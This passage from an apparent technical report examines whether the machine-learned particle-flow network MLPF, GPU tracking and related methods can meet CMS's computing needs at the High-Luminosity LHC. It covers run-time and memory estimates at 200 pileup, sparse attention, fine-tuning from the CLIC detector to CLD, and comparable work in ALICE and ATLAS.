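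The *Physics Briefing Book* (2025), prepared for the update of Europe's particle-physics strategy, concludes that the planned physics programme will fit a flat budget only with significant research and development. CMS set out its plans in a conceptual design report, listed under March 2026 in CERN's *LHCC Public Documents*. CERN has scheduled reviews of the experiments' computing plans for 2027.

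*Integration and Performance of New Technologies in the CMS Simulation* (2020) reports that detector simulation used about 40% of CMS's CPU time in 2016. Event generation, simulated electronics, reconstruction and analysis together used 45%, and reconstruction was the largest of these four. Reconstruction's share will probably grow at the HL-LHC, according to the paper, because reconstruction time increases at least in proportion to pileup. PF is only a small part of reconstruction in Run 3, so MLPF alone cannot close the gap.

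The increase will be even steeper for the High-Level Trigger, which will receive up to 750,000 events a second, nearly seven times as many as now. *The High-Level Trigger for the CMS Phase-2 Upgrade* (2022) projected that the trigger would need 24 to 53 times the computing power of the current system's original design. CMS aims to split the trigger's processing power equally between CPUs and GPUs for the first HL-LHC run, but PF in its present form cannot use the GPUs.

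### What three times the pileup would do to MLPF

MLPF's run time was steady in the Run 3 test, but the GPU had plenty of spare capacity. If tripling the pileup triples the number of elements, an event would have about 15,000. Attention would need nine times as many multiplications and the rest of the network three times as many, raising the total from about 100 billion to about 770 billion.

How this affects the run time depends on how busy the GPU is. The table extrapolates from the Run 3 averages of 110 milliseconds for PF and 20 for MLPF, assuming the same hardware:

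| Method and assumption | Time per event at 200 pileup |
|---|---|
| PF, growing with the number of elements | 330 ms |
| PF, growing with the square of that number | 990 ms |
| MLPF, growing with the number of elements | 60 ms |
| MLPF, growing with the amount of arithmetic | 150 ms |

MLPF would be faster than PF in every case, by a factor of about 2 to 16. The lower part of the range seems more likely, because Pérez-Calero Yzquierdo describes total reconstruction time as growing linearly with pileup. If PF's run time also grows linearly, MLPF would be 2.2 to 5.5 times as fast. The new calorimeter could also produce more clusters per collision than the old one, which would increase both methods' run times further.

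The developers' only published estimate for 200 pileup concerns memory. *Full event interpretation with machine-learning-based particle-flow reconstruction in the CMS detector* extrapolates linearly from about 150 MB per event in Run 3 and concludes that one L4 card could support about 40 parallel streams, each processing one event at a time. Tripling the memory to 450 MB per event would allow 53 streams on a 24 GB card, so the figure of 40 leaves some margin. The estimate does not cover how quickly the streams would process their events.

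The estimate also depends on FlashAttention. Without it, the attention weights of a single layer would take up 7.2 GB for an event with 15,000 elements, and an L4 could hold only three such events. The lack of inference support for AMD cards is therefore a more serious limitation for the HL-LHC than it is now.

The 2021 test of MLPF at a pileup of 200 is weak evidence of how it would perform after the upgrade, because the test used a different network and a simplified simulation of a detector like the present one.

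### Where the network could save computation

To reduce the computing demands further, the developers plan to investigate sparse or block attention, quantization, pruning, and asynchronous or batched execution. Sparse attention could help the most, because comparing pairs of elements would take about 90% of the arithmetic at 15,000 elements.

Sparse attention calculates weights only for selected pairs of elements. One form, block attention, groups the elements and compares only certain groups. For example, it could divide the 15,000 elements into 15 regions of 1,000 and compare each element only with those in its own region and two neighbouring ones. That would reduce the number of pairs from 225 million to 45 million and the total number of multiplications from 770 billion to about 220 billion. Most particles deposit their energy within a small area, so the network might lose little accuracy.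 However, a poor choice of regions could separate a track from its cluster, as with the bins in the first version of MLPF.

Quantization could also speed up the comparisons, for example by using 8-bit numbers instead of the current 16-bit ones. But an 8-bit number can take only 256 values, which may be too coarse for predicting momentum, so the developers might have to keep some layers at higher precision.

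Pruning individual parameters would save less. They account for only the remaining 10% of the arithmetic, so removing half of them would reduce the total by about 5%. Removing whole attention heads would save more, because each head compares all the pairs separately.

Batching may become less useful as events grow, because a single event with 15,000 elements already gives the GPU far more work to do in parallel than one with 5,000. Asynchronous execution would become more useful, because CPU threads would otherwise wait longer for the GPU.

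### Retraining for a different detector

Physicists would have to retune PF for the upgraded detector. Mokhtar and colleagues say such rule-based programs have hundreds of parameters that depend on the detector. With MLPF, physicists would instead simulate the new detector, update the inputs and retrain the network. They would still have to define the target and check the results, but they would not need to write new rules for every kind of overlap.

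Training for Run 3 took roughly 480 GPU-hours. Training on the same number of events with 7.5 times as much arithmetic per event would take about 3,600 GPU-hours, or 19 days on eight GPUs. Simulating the training events could be a larger obstacle. Fine-tuning reduces the number of events needed by starting from a network that has already learned to reconstruct particles in another detector.

To adapt their network from the proposed CLIC detector to the similar CLD, Mokhtar and colleagues first trained it on 21.6 million CLIC events with pairs of top quarks, W bosons or lighter quarks. They then fine-tuned it on different-sized samples of CLD top quark events. They used a learning rate ten times lower than for a network trained from scratch, so that the new events would adjust what the network had learned without erasing it. For samples smaller than a million events, they repeated the training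 three times to check that the results did not depend on chance.

| Result on CLD events | Events with fine-tuning | Events from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Same training objective (validation loss) | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Similar accuracy on nearly all particle measures | 100,000 | 4 million |
| Jets and missing transverse momentum comparable with rule-based particle flow | 100,000 | at least 1 million |

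With 100,000 CLD events, fine-tuning gave a 30% better jet resolution than training from scratch. With 4 million, the two networks performed equally well on jets and missing transverse momentum. Fine-tuning therefore reduced the amount of training data needed but did not improve the best accuracy achieved. The CLIC-trained network still needed fine-tuning, because its loss on CLD events was 13.84 beforehand and 3.81 afterward.

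The size of the first training sample also mattered. Mokhtar and colleagues repeated the study with a network first trained on only a million CLIC events. It performed as well as the original after fine-tuning on 100 CLD events, but clearly worse with 1,000 or more. A large general sample is therefore worthwhile mainly if physicists can reuse the network for several detectors or several versions of one detector.

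The saving could be considerable for CMS. The 4.2 million CLD events took up about 2 TB, with roughly 140 tracks and clusters per event. If storage grows in proportion to the number of these elements, a million events at 200 pileup would take up about 50 TB. If CMS needed only a tenth as many events, it could more easily repeat the training whenever the simulation changes.

The CMS upgrade is a harder test of fine-tuning than the move from the CLIC detector to CLD. CLD has a wider tracker and a shallower HCAL than the CLIC detector, but their calorimeters use the same absorber materials and their collisions have no pileup. CMS will change the type of calorimeter at both ends and extend the tracker, while pileup triples. The new clusters will also have different measurements, so part of the Run 3 network may have to be trained from scratch. Nobody has published a test of fine-tuning from the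 present CMS detector to the upgraded one.

### Moving tracking and clustering to GPUs

CMS can also meet part of the need by making rule-based programs run in parallel. Vourliotis presents a new tracking sequence for the trigger, tested on simulated top quark events at 200 pileup in the upgraded detector. The old sequence took about half of the trigger's computing time. It started from small groups of hits, called seeds, and tried to extend each into a track, but up to 80% of the seeds were false. It also made several passes over the hits, while the new sequence makes only one.

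The new sequence uses three programs:

- Extended Patatrack builds seeds on the GPU from at least four hits, mostly in the inner tracker. Fewer than 10% of its seeds are false.
- Line Segment Tracking (LST) also runs on the GPU. The outer tracker has pairs of closely spaced sensors, and LST joins their hits into short segments and then into longer ones. It can find particles that originate up to 60 cm from the beam line.
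- mkFit extends the seeds into full tracks on the CPU, applying the same instruction to several numbers at once.

| Part of the trigger reconstruction | Time saved on CPUs alone | Time saved with GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel tracking | 6% | 93% |
| Building tracks | 35% | 64% |
| Everything | 9% | 33% |

The test machine had a 64-core AMD processor and two Nvidia T4 cards. A 33% reduction in processing time lets each CPU core handle about 50% more events in the same time. The new sequence finds about as many genuine tracks as the old one and far fewer false ones.

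MLPF needs finished tracks, which these programs would supply. Fewer false tracks would give it cleaner input, although the developers would have to train it on the new tracks. Faster tracking also strengthens the case for MLPF. The percentages in the table imply that tracking took a little over 40% of the old total time and takes about 14% of the new total. The unchanged steps, including the trigger's fast version of PF, now take about 86%, so CMS will have to speed up some of them to gain much more.

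GPU versions of clustering would provide input for MLPF as well as for PF. CMS has already moved the existing PF clustering to GPUs, and Redjeb describes TICL, a framework that is designed for different kinds of processors and will build clusters in the new calorimeter. A complete GPU version of PF, or the improved linking rules that Hinzmann announced for the upgrade, would instead be an alternative to MLPF.

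The rule-based programs have the practical advantage of running on more kinds of hardware. Physicists wrote Extended Patatrack and LST with Alpaka, a programming tool that lets the same code run on CPUs and on both Nvidia and AMD GPUs. MLPF's fast version needs recent Nvidia cards, so it can't run on the T4 cards used in the tracking test.

ALICE, the LHC experiment that specialises in collisions of heavy nuclei, does more than 90% of its online processing on GPUs without a network like MLPF (Rohr, 2026, *Usage of GPUs for ALICE Run 3 Offline Reconstruction on the GRID*). For offline work, moving two more steps to GPUs increased throughput by 29%. In 2026, ALICE became the first LHC experiment to use GPUs at an external computing site for offline reconstruction, when it ran a production campaign on Perlmutter, a supercomputer in California (Rohr, 2026, *Usage of GPUs for ALICE Reconstruction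 in the ALICE Online Compute farm*). CMS would need similar arrangements to run MLPF on a large scale.

### Learned tracking and large pretrained models

Neural networks could take over tracking as well. Tracking is one of the largest parts of reconstruction time in ATLAS, and that time rises markedly above 60 collisions per crossing, according to *Track and Vertex Reconstruction with the ATLAS Inner Detector* (2026). ATLAS has tested a transformer called MaskFormer in the crowded centres of energetic jets, where two particles can leave a single signal in the pixel sensors. The standard program usually assigns such a signal to only one track. MaskFormer represents each possible particle with a learned query, and its attention mechanism can assign the same signal to several queries.

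Giacalone reports that MaskFormer found up to 30% more charged particles at high momentum than the standard program. In simulated decays of a hypothetical heavy particle into two quarks, it found close to 80% of charged particles above 1 TeV, while the standard program found fewer than 60%. This is a proof of concept for accuracy in jet centres and does not show that learned tracking would save computing time across a whole event. A similar program in CMS would give MLPF tracks that it now lacks. HitPF, the proposal that takes individual calorimeter hits as input, would replace both MLPF and the clustering step before it.

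Some physicists hope to train large general models once and adapt them to many tasks. Mokhtar and colleagues present their fine-tuned network as a step toward this. They also point to self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabeled data, for example by filling in hidden parts of an event. Such a network could learn from real collisions, but it would still need simulated events to learn which particles caused the signals.

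An ATLAS study of networks that identify the quark behind a jet suggests using extra computing mainly to train on more jets, not to enlarge the network. According to Giacalone, with ten times the computing, it is best to use about eight times as many jets and a network only about 26% larger. MLPF may behave the same way, since its developers found that more events helped and extra attention layers did not.

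CERN and the French AI company Mistral agreed in October 2026 to develop a "Large Physics Model". They would train it on measurements, analyses, publications and theory to help answer physics questions, according to *CERN en Mistral sluiten verbond in kunstmatige intelligentie* ("CERN and Mistral form an alliance in artificial intelligence") from Nikhef, the Dutch institute for subatomic physics. Nikhef researcher Sascha Caron suggested that AI could eventually automate the whole chain of analysis in a single process. A system that did this from raw detector signals could replace MLPF. The model Nikhef describes would instead work with experimental results, which still depend on PF or MLPF to reconstruct the particles.
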